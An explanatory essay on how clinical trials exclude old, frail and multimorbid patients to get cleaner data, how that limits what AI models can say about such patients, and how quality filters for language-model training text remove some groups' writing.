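# When the cleanest training data comes from the least representative people

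## The question and the terms it uses

A randomised controlled trial measures a treatment's effect by randomly assigning volunteers to receive either the treatment or something else, often a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of the treatment's effect. But not everyone can volunteer. *Pre‐Screening in Clinical Trials* (Armitage, 2025) reports that trials routinely leave out groups including older adults and patients who have several illnesses, take many medicines, or have cognitive impairment or a history of drug reactions. Doctors still have to treat these people, and some now put their questions to AI models.

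Suppose a company tests a new blood-pressure drug in 2,000 otherwise healthy 55-year-olds. Nearly all of them take their pills, few drop out, and the drug prevents strokes. A year later, a doctor asks an AI model whether to prescribe it to a frail 85-year-old woman with kidney disease. The model replies fluently that the drug lowers the risk of stroke, but the trial included nobody like her. Her kidneys clear the drug slowly, she takes eight other medicines, and a bad fall may threaten her more than a stroke does. According to *Does oral sodium bicarbonate therapy improve function and quality of life*, the protocol of a trial in older kidney patients, most people with chronic kidney disease are old and many are frail, but the older people who enter trials often lack the frailty and multiple illnesses of ordinary patients.

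Is that reply too confident, and did the tidiness of the trial help to make it so? A "yes" to both depends on a chain of three claims:

1. Leaving out people whose results would vary a lot makes a body of data cleaner.
2. An AI model learns more from cleaner data than from messier data on the same subject.
3. The model then applies what it learned to the people left out, with more confidence than the data justify.

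Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Excluding patients may well make a trial's data cleaner, and a model may still learn no more from the trial report than from a thousand forum posts about the drug. Or models may learn best from clean sources, even though the patients excluded for their own safety would have added hardly any noise. A model might also apply everything it learns too broadly, whether the source is clean or not, because writers seldom mention whom the investigators studied. And a model that has learned the trial's results thoroughly may also have learned its eligibility criteria (the rules that decide who may enter), so it can reply that nobody has tested the drug in patients like this one. Even if all the claims are true, the overconfident answer may do no harm, because the drug may happen to work in the 85-year-old as it did in the trial.

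### Signal, noise and the word "clean"

The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the pattern to be learned divided by the size of the variation that obscures it. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average. Among the 55-year-olds, individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the ratio is 1. In a mixed group of older patients, the average drop is the same but the standard deviation is 20, so the ratio is one half. Because the uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, the mixed group needs four times as many people to yield an equally precise estimate. This gives investigators a reason to exclude the mixed group.

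Noise in this sense depends on what was measured. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines it as the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, and attributes it to variables missing from the data. Differences in kidney function, for example, may explain part of the scatter among the older patients. Recording kidney function would then let a model learn that part, so it would no longer be noise. Dropping the patients would remove the scatter too, but would also discard the information it contains.

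"Clean" is a looser word, and people use it for at least four properties. One is accurate outcomes, such as a recorded stroke that a scan has confirmed. Errors and random variation in the outcome a model learns to predict are called label noise. Another property is similar participants. Armitage gives two purposes for strict entry rules, to protect patients and to "minimise variability". The second makes results scatter less but doesn't make any single record more accurate. Either property can occur without the other, as when a registry of very different patients records every death correctly.

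When applied to text, "clean" usually describes the writing. Developers of language models collect enormous amounts of text and then clean it; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filters that remove harmful content and duplicates. A quality filter is a rule or a trained classifier that decides which documents to include. Selecting for orderly, grammatical prose doesn't necessarily select for truth, since a beautifully written press release can be wrong.

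Agreement can also make data look clean. A hundred web pages that all give the same figure for the drug's benefit look cleaner than a hundred that give different figures, but if the matching pages all copied the figure from one trial, they amount to one piece of evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that consult one another. Systems with a common training history may agree because they make the same errors.

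The distinction between language models and prediction models matters for the chain because its first claim is about similar participants, and a language model learns only from text. A trial's narrowness can help such a model learn only if it affects what people write. For example, a narrow trial might produce one clear sentence that guidelines and textbooks then repeat, where experience with mixed patients would have produced hedged and conflicting accounts. This extra step is plausible but needs its own evidence. Developers fit a prediction model directly to patient records to output a risk, so the variation among patients is in its training data.

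### Rare, noisy and absent groups

A model can do badly on the old and frail for reasons that call for quite different repairs. Chen and colleagues describe the error for a group as a curve that falls as the number *n* of its members in the training data grows, roughly

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where α and β set how large the error is at the start and how fast it falls, and δ is a floor that no amount of data removes. The floor consists of the noise plus whatever the model's form prevents it from fitting.

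A rare group sits high on the curve because *n* is small. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a handful of patients barely affects that total, so the model may never learn what is distinctive about them. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes this problem. More patients of the same kind will help. A noisy group can be very large and still have a high floor, and the remedy is to measure more about each person, such as a frailty score. Unreliable measurements cause a similar problem. In the linear models that *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses, neither more data nor a separate model for the group closes the gap. The paper proposes repeating the measurements, estimating their error and correcting for it.

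A group that is absent from the training data has no curve. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem, in which a characteristic is "totally missing" from the training data but present when people use the model. Developers often handle rare groups by counting each member several times, which can't help when the data contains no members to count. Somebody must either gather data on the missing people or assume that what holds for the others holds for them. Epidemiologists call the condition that fails here overlap, or positivity. It requires that every kind of person in the target population (the people about whom somebody has to decide) also appears in the study.

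The same woman can fall into all these categories, depending on the source. The drug trial includes nobody like her. A national registry may have a few dozen such patients, and the records of a large hospital may have thousands, with half their medicines unrecorded. Collecting more data would help with the registry but do little for the hospital records. It would help with the trial only if the investigators first changed the entry rules.

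### Which differences between populations matter

A trial has internal validity if its estimate is unbiased for its own participants. External validity is how well the result holds for people and settings outside the study. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trial can have one without the other. *Excluded versus included patients in a randomized controlled trial* (Daitch, Paul and colleagues, 2021) divides external validity into population validity, which concerns other people, and ecological validity, which concerns other conditions, such as a clinic with no research nurse to telephone patients who forget their pills.

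*Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trial of aspirin in American male physicians. In 1988 its investigators asked whether the benefit would extend to physicians who had been unwilling or ineligible to take part, and to American men who were not physicians. Epidemiologists now call extending the result to the other physicians generalisability, because the investigators had drawn their sample from that profession. Men in other occupations could never have entered the trial, so applying the result to them is a matter of transportability, which concerns whether, and under what assumptions, a result from one population can be computed for another.

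Most differences between two populations are irrelevant to the effect of a treatment. The 55-year-olds and the 85-year-old may differ in both eye colour and kidney function. If the drug has the same effect in brown-eyed and blue-eyed people, enrolling only brown-eyed people does not make the trial's results misleading. Kidney function matters because it changes how much of the drug stays in the blood. An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends. *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* states that a trial's estimate stops representing the target population when effect modifiers also influence who gets into the trial. Exclusion by age, frailty or kidney disease is worrying because these characteristics are likely to be effect modifiers.

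Whether something modifies an effect also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Suppose the drug halves everyone's risk of stroke, so that the risk drops from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100 in the trial and from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100 for the 85-year-old. The ratio is the same at both ages, but the difference is 2 percentage points in the trial and 10 for the 85-year-old, so age modifies the effect only when it is measured as a difference. A doctor who must weigh strokes prevented against falls caused needs the difference, and would be misled by the claim that the drug "works the same in the elderly" if it referred to the ratio.

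Webster-Clark and colleagues conclude that anyone who carries a risk difference over to a new population, for instance by giving more weight to the trial participants who resemble it, needs to adjust only for characteristics that modify the difference and are distributed differently in the two populations. Odds ratios and hazard ratios may also require adjustment for variables that don't modify them, because the ratio for a whole group need not be an average of the ratios for its parts.

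All this concerns the effects of treatments. Predicting who will die within the year is harder, because a model must also account correctly for everything that raises or lowers the risk of death, including factors that don't change the drug's effect.

### Wrong, and confidently wrong

A model makes an ordinary error if it gives the drug a 60 percent chance of helping the 85-year-old and the drug doesn't help. The error is worse if the model gave a 99 percent chance, because the doctor probably won't look further, as they might have at 60 percent. The third claim in the chain is about this overconfidence, so measuring accuracy alone cannot test it.

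Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If *c* is the confidence and *Y* equals 1 when the prediction comes true, Lin and colleagues give the condition as Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the model uses. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* applies this to heart surgery. If a model is calibrated, about 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk of death will die. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence.

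That average can hide errors for the people at issue here. Suppose a model assigns a 10 percent risk of death to each of 1,000 surgical patients, of whom 900 are middle-aged and 100 are frail and old. If 63 of the middle-aged patients (7 percent) and 37 of the frail patients die, the total is 100 deaths in 1,000. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it understates the risk for the frail patients by a factor of nearly four. The definition in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, likewise requires only that confidence match accuracy "on average". A good score on a whole test set therefore does not show that a model is well calibrated for any group within it, let alone for a group missing from the test set. The example also shows that a calibrated model can be uninformative, because this one assigns every patient the same risk.

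Low confidence can also mean different things. Patients like the 85-year-old may respond so variously that nobody could predict the outcome for one of them, or nobody may have studied them. Statisticians call the first case aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and Lin and colleagues stress that the two warrant different actions. Missing knowledge is a reason to look something up or hand the case to someone else, while irreducible variation is a reason to plan for several outcomes. The two are hard to tell apart inside a language model. In theory, one measures missing knowledge by how much the answers differ across a range of models that are all compatible with the data. A deployed system is a single model, so there are no other answers to compare, and a naive calculation attributes all its uncertainty to irreducible variation, even the part that comes from missing knowledge.

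### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the model a huge, varied body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as medical questions with good answers, or reward it for responses that people prefer.

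A model's weights contain no entry for the drug trial, so researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour or internal activity whether it holds a given fact. Reciting a sentence is the weakest sign. In an example from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore use "knowledge" only for information that a model has stored independently of the wording it was trained on, and call the rest memorisation.

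*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model "encodes" a fact and whether it "knows" it. A model encodes a fact if it reproduces it in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the answer. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. These questions test the fact in both directions, such as from a band to the club where it first played and from the club to the band, with two phrasings for each direction. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graded measure, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the model scores the right one higher. An experiment on whether models learn more from clean sources can have different results under each of these definitions,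 since a model may recite a source perfectly but be unable to answer any questions from it.

Two separate facts matter for the 85-year-old. The drug prevents strokes, and the investigators tested it in healthy people of about 55. A model can learn the first fact without the second, or learn both but produce the second only when the question mentions the trial.

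## How clinical trials get cleaner data by leaving people out

The idea that leaving people out makes data cleaner rests on the arithmetic of trial size. Suppose investigators give the blood-pressure drug to *n* patients and a placebo to another *n*, and individual results in each group have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/*n*). Investigators commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For that, the true effect Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

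*n* ≈ 16σ²/Δ².

A trial needs 16 × 400/100 = 64 people per group to detect the drug's 10-point effect on blood pressure in the mixed older patients, who have a standard deviation of 20. The 55-year-olds have half that standard deviation, so a trial of them needs a quarter as many people, or 16 per group. The saving is considerable because a company has to find, treat and monitor every participant.

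The size of the effect matters just as much. Patients who don't take their pills get no benefit from them and lower the group's average. If a third of the patients take nothing, the average effect falls by a third, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many people.

### Choosing patients who will give a clear result

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this kind of selection "enrichment". Its *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as using any patient characteristic to choose a study population in which a drug's effect, if it has one, is easier to detect than among unselected patients. A company can reduce variability by choosing patients whose measurements are steady and lie in a narrow range. It can choose people at high risk of the event the drug is meant to prevent, which the FDA calls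 prognostic enrichment. Or it can choose people who are especially likely to respond to the drug, which is called predictive enrichment.

Some of the methods on the FDA's list for decreasing variability exclude nobody who has the disease, such as checking each diagnosis carefully and training staff to apply the entry rules consistently. Most of the others remove patients. Companies may exclude people who take similar or interacting drugs, who probably couldn't tolerate the new drug, or whose other illnesses would probably stop them from finishing. They may also exclude people likely to drop out for nonmedical reasons, such as difficulty getting to the clinic. The 85-year-old, with her kidney disease and eight other medicines, could be excluded for several of these reasons.

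Investigators can also test candidates in a run-in period before the trial, usually on a placebo, and randomise only those who pass. The Veterans Administration's blood-pressure studies of the 1960s and 1970s gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. Only patients whose urine fluoresced at two consecutive visits entered the trial. The Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin in American male doctors, used an 18-week run-in and dropped about a third of those it screened because they reported taking their pills poorly. The remaining doctors' adherence over the next five years was 90 percent, which, according to the FDA, greatly increased the study's power to detect an effect. If the excluded third had joined and taken no pills, adherence would have been about 60 percent and the trial would have needed more than twice as many participants.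 That assumption is extreme, since people who forget some pills still take others, but under a milder one the run-in still greatly reduces the number of participants needed.

People who take their pills reliably also tend to differ from other people in other ways. The FDA does not accept analyses that discard poor adherers after randomisation, partly because the Coronary Drug Project found in 1980 that adherence was correlated with outcome even among patients on a placebo. The placebo is unlikely to have caused the difference, so the good adherers probably differed from the others to begin with. Removing poor adherers before randomisation keeps the comparison fair, because both groups lose the same kind of people, but it makes the participants less typical.

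Investigators can remove another source of scatter by first giving everyone a placebo for a few weeks and excluding those who improve. Blood pressure, pain and low mood fluctuate, and patients tend to enter trials when they are at their worst. Many then improve without treatment because an unusually bad reading is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Excluding them leaves patients whose symptoms persist, among whom a drug's effect is easier to see.

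The FDA warns that some of the methods on its list can yield too little information about the elderly, people with several illnesses and people who take several drugs. It also says it is "not clear" that illnesses that don't affect the outcome, or medicines unrelated to the drug under test, interfere with measuring the drug's effect. Arthritis, for example, adds no scatter to a count of strokes, so excluding patients who have it would lose information about them without making the trial more precise.

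### When sicker patients give the clearer answer

Including old and ill patients can make a drug's effect easier to detect when a trial counts strokes, even though they added noise in the blood-pressure example. In the earlier example, the drug halved the risk of stroke in both groups, from 4 to 2 in 100 among the trial's participants and from 20 to 10 in 100 among patients like the 85-year-old. By the standard calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, a trial with the same 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about 1,100 healthy people per group but only about 200 of the older patients, because few healthy 55-year-olds have strokes. The advantage shrinks if many of the older patients stop taking their pills or die of something else first.

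This is the reasoning behind prognostic enrichment. For example, the heart-failure drug enalapril was first tested in people with the most severe grade of the disease, in a trial called CONSENSUS. Within six months, 44 percent of the placebo group had died. Enalapril cut mortality by 40 percent, and the trial needed only 253 patients to show it. According to the FDA, later trials in less ill people needed 2,000 to 4,000. The sickest patients also had a larger relative benefit, which made the effect even easier to detect.

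Whether excluding patients makes trial data cleaner depends on the outcome being measured and on why those patients are hard to study. Leaving out frail people may make average blood pressure less variable, but in a trial that counts strokes or deaths, it may remove many of those events.

Predictive enrichment can reduce the number of patients a trial needs even further. If a quarter of people with a disease respond to a drug and the rest get no benefit, the average effect in an unselected group is a quarter of the effect in responders. Because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the unselected trial needs 16 times as many people. If the others get half the benefit, the ratio falls to 2.6. Trastuzumab works against tumours that make too much of a protein called HER2, about a quarter of breast cancers. It lengthened survival by about five months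 in patients with such tumours. The FDA estimates that a trial in all patients with advanced breast cancer would have shown a gain of less than two months, which might not have been enough to justify the drug's harm to the heart.

A doctor prescribing trastuzumab can run the HER2 test used in the trial and treat the same kind of patient. Other forms of selection don't come with such a test. In the 1970s, investigators testing drugs for irregular heartbeats gave every patient the drug, then randomised only those who responded. A result obtained this way shows that the drug works in some people, but doctors can't use it to identify them in advance. The FDA cautions that unselected patients may do substantially worse than the trial's average, and wants labels to state this and name the populations that nobody studied.

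### How many people trials leave out

He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, collected 50 studies that had applied the entry rules of real trials to groups of real patients. Together the studies covered 305 trials in 31 conditions. The median trial would have excluded 77.1 percent of the patients with the condition it was testing a treatment for, and only 16 of the trials would have excluded fewer than a quarter. The rates varied greatly by disease:

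| Condition | Trials | Median share of patients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 17 | 96.0% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 51 | 84.3% |
| High blood pressure | 22 | 83.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7 | 81.7% |
| Heart failure | 25 | 65.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4 | 34.9% |

The headline figure probably contains errors in both directions. Some studies compared a trial with patients for whom its treatment was never intended, which inflates the exclusion rate. The average was 59.9 percent in the 126 comparisons that He and colleagues judged to be at low risk of bias. But most studies could check only some of a trial's rules, so even the better comparisons may miss exclusions. Trials therefore seem to commonly exclude more than half of the patients whose treatment they are supposed to guide.

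Not all of those patients are old or have several illnesses. The underlying studies stated which rules they had applied for 174 trials. The most common rule, which appeared in 142 of them, concerned disease severity and usually selected patients with more severe or less well-controlled disease. Rules that excluded people for other illnesses appeared in 117 trials, and rules about age in 86. Many of the excluded patients must therefore have had mild disease. Unlike the frail 85-year-old, they may be less sick than the trial participants whose results their doctors rely on.

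The most extreme figure comes from research on sleeping pills. In *Inclusion and Exclusion Criteria of Clinical Trials for Insomnia*, Huls, Abdulahad and colleagues (2018) gathered the entry criteria of 88 registered trials and surveyed 519 people with sleep problems, recruited through Facebook. Only 2 met every criterion the survey covered. But no single trial used all these criteria, so the figure doesn't measure anyone's chance of entering one. Three-quarters of the respondents also lacked a formal diagnosis of insomnia, which a trial's own doctor could have provided. Still, an earlier study of recruitment for two insomnia trials found that only 4 percent of the people who made contact in the United States got in, and none in the Netherlands.

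A high exclusion rate doesn't show whether trial participants differ from other patients in ways that matter. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) examined 52 studies in cardiology, mental health and cancer. Some compared trial participants with ordinary patients, who were often older and more often female. Others counted how many ordinary patients the entry rules would have excluded. In 37 of the 52 studies (71.2 percent), the investigators concluded that the trial samples were unrepresentative or that the differences might limit how widely the results applied. These were the investigators' own opinions, though, and were only loosely related to the exclusion rates. In one study of heart-attack patients, the rules would have excluded 84.5 percent of people in one registry and 90.6 percent in another,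 but the investigators still considered the populations similar or the results generalisable.

The guidelines doctors use to choose treatments also rely mostly on trials that exclude some patients. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *External validity limitations of randomized trials*, examined the trials cited in 33 guidelines for adult intensive care published between 2015 and 2020. Of 1,231 citations, only 107 (8.7 percent) were to trials with no exclusion criteria. Pregnancy was an exclusion in 29.5 percent of citations, imminent death in 19.2 percent and impaired kidneys in 14.2 percent. Under-18s were excluded even more often, but the guidelines were for adults. These figures count exclusion rules, so they don't measure how many patients each trial turned away. No single medical exclusion was universal, and most citations were to trials that reported no rule against kidney disease.

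Some of the selection happens outside the written eligibility rules. Van Deudekom, Postmus and colleagues (2017) note in *External validity of randomized controlled trials in older adults, a systematic review* that a protocol requiring three clinic visits a week will discourage people who have trouble walking or have no one to take them. Healthier old people may also be more willing to volunteer. Doctors select patients too. In a study of breast cancer, 18 percent of doctors said they had not offered a trial to eligible older patients because other illnesses might have affected the patients' response to treatment.

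Readers often can't tell from a published trial whether frail people were left out. Van Deudekom and colleagues checked 300 trials whose participants had an average age of at least 60, and only two reported any measure of frailty. A doctor, or anyone summarising a trial, may read that it enrolled people up to the age of 90 and still not know whether the 90-year-olds were frail.

### Safety, precision and habit

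Some exclusions are meant to protect patients. FDA's *Enhancing the Diversity of Clinical Trial Populations* (2020) explains that early in a drug's development, nobody may know what dose suits a person with kidney or liver damage, or what the drug would do to a fetus. Excluding patients for that reason can be right even if including them would not have made the results more variable.

Other rules persist because investigators copy them. The FDA acknowledges that some have become a template "across trials", and the laboratory-values guidance in its series *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2026) gives examples. Some drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, especially when potassium is low, so protocols commonly require potassium within the normal range. This also excludes people whose level is slightly high, though their risk is no greater. Many African Americans have an inherited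 trait, Duffy null, that is associated with low counts of a type of white blood cell but not with more infections. Requiring a standard minimum count excludes some of them without making anyone safer.

A single exclusion rule can reflect safety, precision and habit at once. A rule against kidney disease may protect patients from a drug that builds up in the blood, reduce variation in how much of it they absorb and clear, and be copied from the company's last trial. This makes it hard to say how much exclusion is meant to produce cleaner data. Van Spall and colleagues tried to sort exclusions by justification in 2007, using a scheme that Huls and colleagues later applied to insomnia. Under this scheme, a criterion is strongly justified if it prevents the treatment from being harmful or irrelevant, potentially justified if it concerns adherence, and poorly justified if it has no clear link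 to the disease, the side effects or the result. These classes correspond roughly to safety, precision and habit. Van Spall and colleagues found poorly justified exclusions in 84.1 percent of the trials they sampled from leading medical journals.

The insomnia survey suggests that removing poorly justified criteria might achieve little by itself. Those criteria excluded 67.1 percent of respondents, but the potentially justified ones excluded 95.0 percent and the strongly justified ones 89.8 percent, and most people failed several criteria. Dropping every poorly justified criterion would have raised the number of eligible people from two to three.

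The classes are also open to dispute. Van Spall and colleagues considered a general exclusion of people with other illnesses poorly justified, because those illnesses vary so much and investigators seldom explain which of them could affect the result. The FDA's 2019 list accepts excluding people whose other illnesses would probably stop them from completing treatment. Both positions are reasonable, because Van Spall and colleagues objected to a blanket rule, while the FDA accepted exclusions based on a specific prediction. Finding out which exclusions make a trial more precise would require measuring how much the excluded patients' outcomes vary. The reviews of exclusion rates counted people and rules but did not measure that variation.

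### What the FDA now asks of companies

The FDA has moved towards asking companies to justify each exclusion. In December 2025 it revised its 2020 guidance as *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends ways to enrol people who resemble a drug's likely users. *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that companies should avoid automatically excluding people who are old, very thin or obese, who have several illnesses, or who take other medicines. Companies should also reconsider strict rules from phase 2 trials, which are fairly small and exploratory, before using them in the larger phase 3 trials that test whether the drug works. The FDA still permits enrichment, but suggests that companies basing their main result on selected patients should consider enrolling a broader group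 for a second, planned analysis. Pregnant women generally remain excluded from trials of new drugs.

The FDA issued three more guidances for cancer trials in July 2026, covering laboratory values, other medicines and gaps between treatments, and performance status, a score of how well a patient manages everyday activities. Under the first, companies should use laboratory values to exclude people only when safety clearly requires it. The guidance on medicines, also titled *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2026), applies a similar test to drug interactions. According to the guidance, the average cancer patient takes five long-term medicines for other conditions, and banning particular medicines can disproportionately exclude older people. Where two drugs interact, a company might change a dose instead of refusing the patient. On performance status, Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA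 Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that a low score may result from the cancer itself and could improve with treatment. Companies could enrol such patients in a separate, planned group.

The FDA now argues that randomised cancer trials gain little from excluding people with abnormal blood tests when there is no evidence of a safety problem. Such people will be in both groups, so investigators can still tell the drug's side effects from problems the patients already had. This is a stricter standard for exclusion than the 2019 enrichment guidance, which treats less scatter as a legitimate reason to exclude someone. Randomisation doesn't reduce the scatter within each group, so the FDA's argument doesn't address the concern about sample size.

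Companies may also ignore this advice, since FDA guidance is not binding. The agency had been encouraging broader enrolment for decades before 2020, with little visible effect on the figures that He and colleagues collected. After adjustment for the type of disease and other differences, the share of patients excluded was 6.5 percentage points lower in trials published from 2012 to 2018 than in those from the late 1990s, a difference that could be due to chance. Entry rules are only part of the problem. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* that fewer than 5 percent of American cancer patients in treatment are in a trial, although more than 70 percent say they would be willing, and that the FDA's cancer centre calls strict criteria "one reason" for this.

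Broader enrolment also brings back the problem of trial size. King & Spalding complain that the FDA hasn't explained how it will distinguish real differences between subgroups from chance. Suppose a company admits 200 frail patients to a trial of 2,000, and their results have twice the standard deviation of everyone else's. The estimate of the drug's effect in the frail patients will be six times as uncertain as the estimate for the other 1,800. Even though the trial now includes people like the 85-year-old, it may not be able to show whether the drug works for them.

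## Who is removed when AI training data is cleaned

Anyone can read a trial's protocol to see which patients it excludes, but the filters that developers use to clean web text score the writing and contain no rules about people. Researchers have therefore had to run the filters on text from known authors or places to find out whose writing they remove.

### How a quality filter works

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a great deal of boilerplate, computer code and pornography. OpenAI used a filter to clean this archive for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. To represent good writing, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular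 on Reddit. Another 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages represented the ordinary web.

They then trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart. It counts the words and short phrases on a page, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results to get a total, *z*. The page's score, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), estimates the probability that the page came from the reference texts. Training finds the weights that best separate the collections. The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7 percent of new documents correctly. To clean the archive, a developer scores every page and either discards those below a cutoff or, as OpenAI did, makes high-scoring pages more likely to be selected. The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference texts, though it is meant to represent quality.

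Some newer filters use a language model's ratings instead. To make FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, developers had Llama 3 grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the grades and used it to score the rest. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping only pages that scored at least 3 cut 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion, while a cutoff of 2 kept 5.4 trillion.

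Developers usually apply several filters in a row. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a standard series of filters on a sample of Common Crawl. Simple rules about language, repetition and common words left 13 percent of the text. Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier cut that to 2.1 percent.

### Whose writing gets low scores

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the GPT-3 filter scored some communities' writing higher than others' by comparing similar texts from different places. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. Larger schools and those in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Where home values were twice as high, for example, a school's average score was only about 1 percentage point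 higher. Combined, the study's regression estimates imply that a school in a wholly urban county, where 60 percent of the neighbourhood's adults have degrees, would score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, though.

Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points.

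Gururangan and colleagues tested whether higher scores reflected merit by comparing them with other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets got indistinguishable scores. The scores of essays from an English-language exam depended far more on the question than on the examiners' marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show whether the filtering left anyone worse served.

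In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used software to extract people's occupations, interests and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, which reveal more about a writer than a school's postcode does. They then ran ten quality and English-language filters on another page from each site. In one test they removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages, so a filter that treated every group alike would have removed about 10 percent from each. A classifier with the same kinds of reference texts as GPT-3's removed 33 percent of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24 percent from estate agents'. When they instead kept only the top-scoring 10 percent, 37 percent of game developers' pages remained. The pattern follows from the reference texts, since Wikipedia and Reddit contain more about games than about home inspection.

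The filters did not consistently favour more privileged groups. Nearly all of them removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', even within the same topic, although the investigators had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores, but people in less prestigious occupations did score slightly lower.

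The English-language filters produced the clearest geographical differences. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained local names that the filter misidentified as foreign text. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports a similar fault in a Somali filter that ranks pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia and gives low ranks to news full of Somali names.

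### Educational value, dialect and word lists

Filtering for educational value also changes who is represented, and how much depends on how strictly a developer filters. In *QuRating* (2024), Wettig, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick the text with more educational value from each of many pairs. They fitted a rating *s* for each text, such that the probability of text B being picked over text A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*s*_B − *s*_A))). They drew training documents at random with probability proportional to e^(*s*/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how strict the selection is. When τ is near zero, only the top-rated documents are selected. At τ = 2, a document one standard deviation above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

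Using τ = 2, Wettig and colleagues selected 10 percent of the pages in the AboutMe collection. The filter kept 16 percent of pages from sites about research and universities, 14 percent from medical sites, and 6 percent from sites about women's fashion. Selecting only the top-rated pages made such differences much larger without raising the average test score. On ten standard tests, models trained on either selection averaged 46.7 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for a model trained on random documents. The researchers didn't test whether the models did worse on subjects or for people that the filter had suppressed.

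*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 collections of training text. Software identified it in 0.03 percent of the documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009 percent of those in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. The paper also tested 16 filters on web texts in this variety and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal reference text doesn't always put a dialect at a disadvantage.

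The software that identified the dialect was often wrong. Speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the documents it picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter would be right to remove. Part of the thirtyfold drop may therefore be a loss of junk, but again, nobody trained a model to find out.

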